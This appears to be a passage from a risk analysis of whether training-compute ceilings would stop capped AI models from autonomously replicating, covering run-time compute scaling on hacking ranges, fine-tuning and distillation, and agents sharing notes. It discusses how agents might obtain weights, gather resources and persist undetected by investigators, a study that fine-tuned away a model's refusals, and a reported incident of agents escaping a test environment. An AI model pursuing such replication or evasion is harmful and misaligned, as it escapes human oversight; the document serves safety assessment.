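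McFadyen and colleagues found evidence of both problems. They let six models submit up to 999 answers to each task and ended a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half of the runs, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right. Even so, 31% of these runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model repeated a wrong answer, and only 0.3% because it ran out of tokens. More tokens would have done little for the models that repeated wrong answers, because they had stopped producing new ones.

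In the other half of the runs, the models were told only that their answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, being allowed to resubmit raised the share of tasks solved by 9 percentage points in these runs, compared with 25 when the models knew whether they were right. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, telling the models whether they were right made no significant difference to how many tasks they eventually solved. Perhaps they could already learn most of what they needed by running commands and looking at the results.

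Models can also mistake a success for a failure. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, some runs without feedback reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### From 10 million to 100 million tokens

AISI's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or agents practise attacks. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten runs with 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three.

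AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. Every model would therefore have had a completion rate of zero in a test that stopped at 10 million.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps, and one that finishes 60% would need about 98.4%. So a small improvement per step can double the completion rate. But with only ten runs for each version of Mythos Preview, the difference between three and six completed runs could be luck.

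Whether returns had flattened at 100 million tokens depends on the model. In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues, who used the newer version, found that three of five models were still improving there. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had flattened by a strict definition, gaining less than one percentage point, or a third of a step, for every tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average.

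*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI with the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern on shorter hacking tasks. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about 8% of the tasks for the first time. But at that rate, going from 100 million to a billion tokens would add only as many points as going from 10 million to 100 million. The cost per success also falls at first and then rises, because the longer runs last, the more of them are ones in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. At that point it is cheaper to stop the run and start again.

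Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, although McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve of its problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. METR similarly found that quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its results.

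These results don't carry over directly to capped models, because weaker models seem to make less use of long runs. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that installed software on eight devices in Anthropic's replication test, also attempted The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next steps or the ability to sustain a long plan.

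AISI says models released before November 2025 often plateaued early because they lost track of their progress and recovered badly from failures. Better post-training might fix these weaknesses without a larger pretraining run. If so, a capped model's poor performance on long runs today would not reliably predict its performance on them three years later.

Slow hardware can also make the larger token budgets impractical. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At the speed of the television boxes in Anthropic's study, an agent would take 29 days to write one million tokens. AISI's count includes many tokens that the agent only reads, which is usually faster than writing them. But even if the agent wrote only a tenth of the million, the writing would take about three days.

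### Exchanging training compute for run-time compute

If a capped model can make up for missing training by working longer, the effect of a ceiling depends on how much extra computation per use offsets a given cut in training compute. Jones measured this trade-off in 2021 for programs that play the board game Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson extended that work for Epoch AI in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), where they added data on language models and made their own estimates of the trade-off.

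| Kind of task | Cut in training compute | Extra run-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific knowledge | about 10× | 10–100× |
| Tasks with a sequence of reasoning steps, or that divide into easier parts | about 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

The last row shows how much checking matters for DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, their main example. If AlphaCode may submit every program it writes, more attempts always help, because one of them might be right. If it may submit only ten, it has to choose among its programs, and it sometimes chooses badly. Its success rate levels off, and extra attempts can make up for only a tenfold cut in training compute.

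Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the last row because they had extended the curve over twice the range of their data. They had seen such large exchanges only in programming and formal proofs. On an easier set of maths problems, the gains from more attempts levelled off even when every correct answer counted.

A newer estimate uses reasoning models, which did not exist in 2023. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares how many tokens the best models at each level of training compute needed to score 70% on a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times (10^1.4) as much run-time compute, although these two token counts differ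 by a factor of only 14.

The difference would be even smaller if measured in operations instead of tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about a third as much computation per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only four or five times the computation. But Ruiloba Portilla compared models from different developers, and some of the smaller ones may have done well because they are newer and their developers used better methods.

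At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 25 times as many tokens for each tenfold reduction in training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 16,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^27. It would probably never match it, because scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in each half-year of releases he examined. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise describes the exchange between training and run-time compute as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude. On most of Ruiloba Portilla's tests, however, the point at which scores levelled off has risen over time.

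According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, increasing run-time compute tenfold is often equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 3 to 10. This figure relies on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it is not independent evidence. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the shift to run-time compute may profoundly affect how governments can regulate AI.

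The rate also varies between tasks. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model gained five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of simulated customer service. Extra tokens seem to help a small model most on tasks it can almost do.

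Developers who expect to use a lot of run-time compute can also plan for it when they train the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates how best to divide a training budget between model size and data if the finished model will make many attempts at each problem. The best choice is consistently a small model trained on far more data than usual, and this remains true after fine-tuning. Under a training-compute ceiling, the smaller model would also be easier to copy.

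### Which parts of replication would benefit?

AISI concludes that extra run-time compute helps most when agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and probably less when feedback is missing, late or unreliable. Its evidence comes from hacking, programming, maths and exam questions, so applying this conclusion to the four ARA abilities involves some guesswork.

Starting a copy should benefit the most from more computation at run time. The agent can find out within minutes whether the new copy produces sensible output, and a failed installation usually does no lasting harm. This is close to the chain with retries and reliable detection, so a model that gets each step right 80% of the time could become fairly dependable.

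More computation at run time does little to help an agent obtain the weights of an open-weight model. An agent trying to steal guarded weights can easily tell whether it has the files, but a failed attempt may alert the people guarding them. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so their results probably overstate how much extra attempts would help against a well-run company.

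More computation at run time helps with some ways of obtaining resources more than others. An agent looking for a badly secured machine can try many of them, and failing on one is little evidence that it will fail on the next, unless it lacks the skill for all of them. A bank's identity check allows few attempts, and the bank may not explain a refusal. An agent trying to earn money gets slow and noisy feedback, because a customer can take weeks to pay or complain. The agent or somebody else also has to pay for the extra computation.

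More computation at run time probably helps least with persisting, apart from simple maintenance. An agent can check every minute whether its server is running and restart it if necessary. But it can't easily check whether an investigator has noticed it, and it may be shut down before it finds out.

Running more copies helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of five copies has a 50% chance of lasting a month. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 97%. If a single cause shuts them all down, such as a provider closing the account that pays for them, the chance is still 50%.

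## How much can fine-tuning add under a compute ceiling?

Gains from fine-tuning stay in the weights, so every copy of the model has them at no extra cost, whereas an operator must pay for extra run-time compute on every task. The gains can also be large. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that six days of training on 64 chips raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 23% to 42% on a test of software repair.

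Fine-tuning uses so little computation that a ceiling would hardly restrict it. How much it can improve a capped model depends much more on what the model learned in pretraining and on the examples and tasks available for fine-tuning.

### What each method changes

Supervised fine-tuning continues the pretraining procedure on a small, chosen set of examples. For instance, the model predicts each next token in a record of an agent repairing a program, and training adjusts the weights to make the recorded token more likely. Developers usually don't train the model to predict tool output, so it learns to imitate only the agent's actions. This method needs worked solutions. It is called distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote them.

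Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check answers, but no solutions. The model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the results. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from it under the common versions of this method, because no attempt is better than the others. Even a success provides little information, whereas imitation corrects the model at every token. An attempt at repairing software, for example, may take fifty steps, and the single result at the end doesn't show which steps mattered.

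Both methods use little compute compared with pretraining. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The DeepSWE run used 64 chips for six days, or 9,216 chip-hours. At about 3.2 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed each of Meta's chips reached when training Llama 3.1, that comes to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because chips do less arithmetic while they generate text or wait for tests to finish. If Alibaba pretrained the starting model, Qwen3-32B, on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning added at most about 0.4%.

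### Two runs on the same model

The DeepSWE team trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 repair tasks from real software projects. The model earned a reward of 1 if its repair passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The team excluded projects that also appear in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software faults it used to test the model. During training, the model began to look for unusual cases that its repair might break and to run the project's existing tests before submitting, without being shown examples of either.

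*CoderForge-Preview* (Together AI, 2026) used distillation on the same base model, Qwen3-32B. A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, made 258,000 attempts at 51,000 tasks, and the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate the 155,000 attempts that passed all tests. Its score rose from 23.0% to 59.4%, according to the dataset card. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data reached 43.0%.

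| Run | Method | Before | After | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 32B | reinforcement learning | 23% | 42.2% | at most about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| CoderForge, 32B | distillation | 23.0% | 59.4% | about 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP |
| CoderForge, 4B | distillation | not given | 43.0% | about 8.0 × 10^20 FLOP |

The compute figures for CoderForge come from the formula C = 6ND. The records contain 6.7 billion tokens, and the larger student model was trained on them about 3.1 times over. The formula leaves out some of the computation that such long records require, so the figures are somewhat low.

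DeepSWE's model also reached 59%, but it needed sixteen attempts at each task, with other models and tests used to choose among them, while the distilled model needed only one. The agents ran in different scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. Together AI also acknowledges that people have questioned how much SWE-bench Verified still measures. But a rise from 23% to 59% is much larger than the scaffold effects that METR and others found in programming.

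Reinforcement learning has produced similar gains elsewhere. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a rise from 20% to 39% on the same test without any teacher model. This 19-point gain came on top of some earlier fine-tuning on successful attempts.

These results are harder to get than the low compute suggests. DeepSWE reports little improvement from two other collections of tasks, often because the model failed every attempt at a problem. It also reports no improvement after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning on a Qwen3-32B model first trained on records of Claude models at work. The successful collection had enough easy tasks for the model to start with and harder ones to move on to. People trying to improve a capped model may therefore spend more effort finding suitable tasks than finding chips.

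### Does reinforcement learning uncover abilities or add them?

Suppose that a pretrained model solves some problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and that after reinforcement learning it succeeds half the time. On a test with a single attempt, it seems to have gained an ability. But with 256 attempts, the original model would have had a

1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92

chance of solving the problem at least once. Training would have made a rare success common without adding anything that the model could never do before.

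Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning usually makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, rather than enabling them to solve new ones. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The trained models also no longer solved some problems that the original models could, because they had stopped trying the unusual approaches those problems needed.

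Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rare successes to check whether it had simply guessed the right number in one of its hundreds of attempts. On a set of school maths problems, the model had solved 25 of the hardest ones, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained a correct derivation. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a program has to pass every test. The original models would also have been fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model sets an upper bound on what current methods can achieve.

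The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on prolonged training. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they argued that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the models had time to explore, and that a model can find new solutions if it trains for longer and on unfamiliar tasks. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the claim more narrowly, as covering some problems that the original model did not solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had already named longer training and interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit.

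Later experiments suggest that both effects can occur in the same run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite the gains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when pretraining had not already covered the task well and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which are among the subjects that pretraining covers best.

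The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised its score on school maths, whether it had one attempt at each problem or 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

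### The dispute over agents

Replication takes many actions and returns results after each one, so studies of agents are more relevant than studies of exam answers. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They trained one version to imitate expert records and another by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

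| Type of question | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without the search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two searches that don't depend on each other | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last type, the model trained with reinforcement learning answered five questions that the original model never did, and never answered one that the original did. These numbers are too small to prove that the agent could do new things, although Zhai and colleagues treat them as proof. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. The reinforcement-learning version answered nine questions that the imitation version never did, while the imitation version answered only one that the reinforcement-learning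 version never did. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after training, did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because in Yue's experiments the original models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

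*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the most informative study. The researchers tested agents on programming, tool use, databases and a game about crossing a frozen lake. The trained agents stayed ahead of the original versions however many attempts both got, but most of the advantage disappeared when agents could take only a few turns. To find out why, the researchers put a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version in identical situations and scored each one's next action. The trained version chose better in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of those on the lake.

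The result changed when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the agent took over: the trained version chose better about two thirds of the time. It completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original, and 51.3% of the lake games, compared with 38.6%. The training had mostly taught the agent to recover from errors. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning improved recovery from failed commands, although recovery remained the agent's weakest skill.

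Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation of how training can add an ability without adding any new action. Each action of the trained agent was one that the original model might well have taken, but the original model was very unlikely to take all of them in a row. Suppose that it would choose the trained agent's action 70% of the time at each of thirty steps, roughly the length of the Fudan replication task. It would reproduce the whole run with probability

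0.7^30 ≈ 0.00002,

or about once in 44,000 attempts. It might succeed by another route, but nobody would find this one by sampling a few hundred times. For a long task, then, an ability can be "already present" at every step and still be new in practice.

However, reinforcement learning can't always teach a model to combine its skills. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combined simple operations. Some models performed every operation reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined tasks, reinforcement learning produced substantial gains in these models. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model completes the whole task and how well it performs each part when given the right starting point.

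### What each answer implies for a capped model

If Yue and colleagues' finding holds for replication tasks, pretraining sets a limit that an evaluator can estimate. The evaluator would give the original model several hundred attempts at each step, and reinforcement learning would be unlikely to teach it a step that it never completed. But training could still make the model much more dangerous. Raising its success rate on each of four steps from 10% to 90% would raise its chance of completing all four from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 3. That difference matters a great deal when an agent gets only a few attempts.

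If prolonged training adds abilities, as Liu and colleagues argued, a step may be within reach of fine-tuning even if the original model failed at it many times. The limit then depends on whether developers can build a series of tasks that leads from what the model can do to what they want it to do. That could take years of work, little of which would count toward training compute.

The studies of agents support an answer between these two. Reinforcement learning seems to help most when a model has the separate skills but rarely completes the whole task, which describes the small models in Anthropic's replication test well. Their failure to finish the sequence is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting limit than failure at every step would be.

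A ceiling on pretraining still matters on this view. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the link between pretraining and reinforcement learning using chess, because small models can learn it and a chess program can check every move. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. Models that were better at predicting human moves after pretraining tended to solve puzzles better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained for longer also improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

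So a model that had less pretraining starts from a lower level and gains less from each round of reinforcement learning. It's uncertain whether this holds for models a hundred times larger, or for agents. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one small model. If a limit covered only pretraining, developers would have good reason to use more compute for reinforcement learning. Returns eventually flatten for any one method, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that different methods level off at different levels of performance, so switching to a better method may still improve a model when adding compute no longer does.

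### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Most fine-tuning studies aim at useful skills, but in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model as dangerous as they could. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, they asked what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. They assumed the attacker had good reinforcement-learning software and millions of dollars for chip time, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

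A further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities. The researchers then trained it on 264 hacking exercises, in which it had to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with security tools, and a web browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

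The training made little difference. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it remained below that of o3, a stronger OpenAI model. On five simulated networks that required a series of steps, every model scored zero without hints. The professional exercises are more informative, because scores of zero can't show whether fine-tuning brought a model closer to success.

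Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the hacking results. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, which did not help. They let the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best, which helped a little. None of these additions raised the score by more than four percentage points. The browser contributed almost nothing, since the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found helpful information in only 4%. Repeated attempts did raise the score, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. Overall, neither fine-tuning nor tools added much in hacking. The study found clearer gains in biology, mostly from removing refusals and from the browser.

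This seems to conflict with DeepSWE, where reinforcement learning almost doubled the score. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so the easy gains had already been made. METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4 in 2024. Llama 3.1 70B is older than most of these training methods, so it probably has more room to improve than gpt-oss did.

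There are also reasons to think a real attacker could do better. The exercises were few and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffold was basic, and Wallace and colleagues cite the Carnegie Mellon toolkit study as a sign that a better one could help. OpenAI also used the results to support releasing the model, although it published the study's weaknesses alongside them. Most of the failures the researchers saw came from poor time management, mistakes in using tools and giving up on promising approaches, not from hacking itself. Broader training as an agent might fix these problems, which more hacking exercises did not.

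### Learning from models above the ceiling

In distillation, a model learns from another model's solutions, so it doesn't have to find them itself. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its original version at every number of attempts they tested. By their measure, distillation had added abilities that reinforcement learning had not.

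Under a ceiling, the teacher may be a model that nobody would now be allowed to train. CoderForge comes close to an example. Its teacher has 35 billion active parameters, judging by the full name given in Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, which is Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter student would need almost as much on the same number of tokens, so a ceiling of 10^24 would rule out both models and a ceiling of 10^25 would allow both. But the 4-billion-parameter student would need only about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well within the lower ceiling.

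That small student scored 43.0%, while the plain model with eight times as many parameters scored 23%. If Alibaba pretrained both on similar amounts of text, the compute-equivalent gain on this test was more than 8, even allowing for some error from the different scaffolds. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would thus have permitted a model that repaired software about as well as DeepSWE's 32-billion-parameter one.

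Running the teacher also took little compute. It wrote 2.9 billion tokens and read 452 billion, but about 90% of those it read were repeats whose results it could reuse. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly less than the larger student's training took. Together AI puts the cost at $130,000. These figures exclude the teacher's own training, which took roughly a thousand times as much compute.

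The records also remain useful without the teacher. Anyone can download CoderForge's dataset, and earlier public collections include thousands of records from two closed models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Even if governments adopted a ceiling and deleted every model above it, developers could still train capped models on saved outputs. But no stronger teacher could appear under an effective ceiling, so distillation alone would mostly bring capped models closer to the best models that existed when the rule took effect.

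### How much ability transfers

The size of the student limits what it can learn. After training on CoderForge's records, the 4-billion-parameter model scored about 16 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one. Nebius used the same teacher for a separate collection of 67,000 attempts and reports 50.3% for a 30-billion-parameter student and 61.7% for a 235-billion-parameter one. These two use only 3 billion and 22 billion parameters per token, so the smaller student did well for a model that takes so little compute to run. The collections and starting models differ, so the scores don't give an exact relation between size and learning.

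A student may also learn a narrower range of skills than its teacher has. The CoderForge records all come from one scaffold, mostly concern fixing bugs, and include no user who interrupts or corrects the agent. Together AI warns that models trained on them may do worse with other tools, on other programming work, or in conversation with a user. This matters for ARA because an agent that has to adapt will meet situations that no training records cover.

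Imitation can remove abilities. In Zhai's experiment, the version that imitated expert records could no longer answer seven of the questions that needed dependent searches, and could newly answer only three. The records came from human annotations rather than a stronger model, but the training method was the same. CoderForge shows no sign of this loss in software repair. With sixteen attempts, its larger student solved 79% of the tasks, compared with 71% for DeepSWE's model.

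Training on a stronger model's outputs doesn't always help either. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on solutions by a forerunner of o3 and saw no improvement, and the DeepSWE team saw none from training on records from Claude. CoderForge had far more examples than most earlier collections and kept only those that passed the tests, which may be why it worked. Developers of a capped model would need a similarly large set of successful records for each ability they wanted to transfer.

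### Training for replication itself

None of these studies fine-tuned a model for the ARA abilities themselves. OpenAI came closest with its hacking exercises. It left out self-improvement, another of the risks it tracks, because it thought the model was far from a high level and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

The evidence on replication is therefore indirect, and it probably applies better to some abilities than others. Installing a model on a new machine resembles the software tasks on which fine-tuning worked well, because a program can quickly check the result. Earning money and persisting are much harder to train for. DeepSWE's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 attempts. If each attempt had to run for a month to test whether an agent could stay in operation, that many attempts would take more than 8,000 years of running time, divided among however many copies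 the developer could afford. Shorter simulations would be cheaper, but they would only train the agent to survive the problems their designers had thought to include.

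## Do improvements accumulate, and can agents make them themselves?

Fine-tuning stores what an agent learns in its weights. An agent with frozen weights has to store its lessons elsewhere, or the next copy starts without them. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares most current agents to people with amnesia, who keep their old skills but can't form new memories. Such an agent may spend an hour working out how to install a program, then another hour on the same problem the next day.

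Notes can prevent some of this waste. In a test by Anthropic, a small model's success rate nearly doubled over five generations of copies that read their predecessors' notes. Agents have had less success designing scaffolds for other agents, and there is little evidence so far that one improvement makes the next one easier.

### Three places to keep what has been learned

Public code is the largest store of accumulated improvements. Programmers publish tools, installers and whole scaffolds, and anyone with an open-weight model can download them. The Carnegie Mellon hacking toolkit shows how much skill people can build into such code.

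This store can grow quickly now that models write much of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That code is mostly Anthropic's own, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. But any tools that strong models write and people publish would remain available after a ceiling took effect, even if training those models became illegal.

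The second store holds written procedures and notes that the model reads before it starts work. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2025) describes a commercial version, Claude's Agent Skills. Each skill is essentially a text file explaining how to do a task, sometimes with scripts attached, and the agent uses it only when needed. One skill helps people write new skills. Notes are easier to produce than code and can cover vaguer matters, such as which error messages are harmless, but the model may misread or ignore the notes.

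The third is the scaffold itself, when a program searches for a better one by changing the prompts, tools and control loop, testing the result, and keeping what works. The final scaffold contains the improvements from all those trials, and another operator can copy it without repeating the search.

A training-compute ceiling does not cover any of these stores. Suppose Qwen3.5-9B reads 10,000 tokens of notes before each job. At 2 operations per parameter per token, reading them takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, or about one five-billionth of the model's estimated training compute.

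### Five generations of notes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in Anthropic's October study of AI worms, also looked at what a parent agent could usefully leave to its copies. Digital Trends compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. A parent agent can similarly pass on prompts, code and notes.

Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 45% of the time at first. Later copies read notes left by earlier ones, and by the fifth generation the success rate was 84%. Digital Trends doesn't name the task, give the number of runs or mention a control group, so the result needs some caution. If both generations had the same number of runs, each had at least 31, because no smaller number gives both percentages after rounding. With 31 runs each, a difference this large would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

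It is harder to say how much of the gain came from useful advice. Running a fifth generation with the same computing budget but no notes, as a control, would show whether the copies simply had more time to work. Running another with notes about an unrelated task would show whether any extra text makes the model more careful.

Retries offer a useful comparison. If failures are independent and the agent notices them, three attempts at 45% give a

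1 − 0.55^3 ≈ 0.83

chance of at least one success. So on the task that Anthropic tested, reading the fifth generation's notes was worth about as much as two extra attempts. An operator who needs one success might as well retry. Notes are better when the same job comes up hundreds of times, as it would for a replicator, or when a failed attempt gives the agent away.

The notes could also matter a lot in a sequence of jobs, which is where Anthropic's small models failed. An agent that succeeds at 45% of jobs will complete eight in a row about once in 600 tries, while one that succeeds at 84% will do it about once in four. This assumes that the notes help equally with all eight jobs, which is optimistic if the jobs involve different machines.

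The result is weak evidence about other parts of ARA. Notes work well if the next copy faces nearly the same problem and the previous copy could tell whether its solution worked. Installing software usually meets both conditions, but earning money doesn't, because feedback is slow and a note about a bank's identity check becomes useless when the bank changes the check.

Agents have also left notes for one another outside experiments on inheritance. Digital Trends points to the Hugging Face incident earlier in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and left such notes while breaking into the company's systems. Those agents were far stronger than Qwen3.5-9B, but sharing notes requires only a place to write that other agents can read.

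### Doing the same job more cheaply

An agent that succeeds most of the time can still learn to do a job with less work. SEA-Eval tests this with 32 tasks arranged in sequences, so that an agent can use what it learned on one task in a later one. Some sequences contain related tasks, some contain unrelated tasks, and some require the agent to infer the user's preferences from earlier work.

Jiang and colleagues compared two agent frameworks, GenericAgent and OpenClaw. Their success rates were similar, between 85% and 96.7%, but on one task OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent. As GenericAgent repeated a task, its token use fell by about 68% in total, because it had turned its earlier experience into a short procedure. OpenClaw's token use barely fell with repetition, and it rose when unrelated tasks came in between.

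A test that recorded only success would have missed the 68% reduction in computation. The reduction lets an agent repeat the task about three times as often with the same computation, which is valuable on slow hardware. But it isn't evidence of a new ability, since the agent could usually do the task already, and repeating a task is nearly the opposite of adapting to a new one.

### How an agent rewrites a scaffold

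Notes leave the rest of the scaffold unchanged. *ReCreate*, from January 2026, lets one agent, the optimiser, rewrite another agent's scaffold. It divides the scaffold into four parts that the optimiser can edit: the model's role and goal, its working procedure, its tools, and its memory.

1. The researchers set some tasks aside for the final test. They give the working agent a minimal scaffold, with little more than instructions for using its environment.
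2. The working agent attempts a batch of the remaining tasks.
3. For each attempt, the optimiser looks for the reason it succeeded or failed. It usually starts with the final error and searches backwards through the records, because the full history is too long to read. It then proposes a change and gives its reason.
4. Once the batch is finished, the optimiser compares its proposals and edits the scaffold only where a change seems likely to help with the whole type of work.
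5. The working agent tries another batch with the new scaffold. After several rounds, the researchers score it on the tasks they set aside.

The changes are often ordinary. On data-analysis tasks, the agents often tested a statistical model on the same data they had fitted it to, which makes almost any model look good. They knew how to test it properly but didn't do so reliably until the scaffold included an instruction to do so. In software repair, agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted answer empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%.

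Reading the records makes the search cheaper as well. Many earlier systems used only the scores of each candidate scaffold, so they had to test many candidates to learn which changes helped. ReCreate reports that one such system, ADAS, cost about $500 to produce a single agent for a set of puzzles, using only 20 sample tasks. The paper also reports that its own system beat both human-designed agents and other automatic methods in thirteen settings across four kinds of work.

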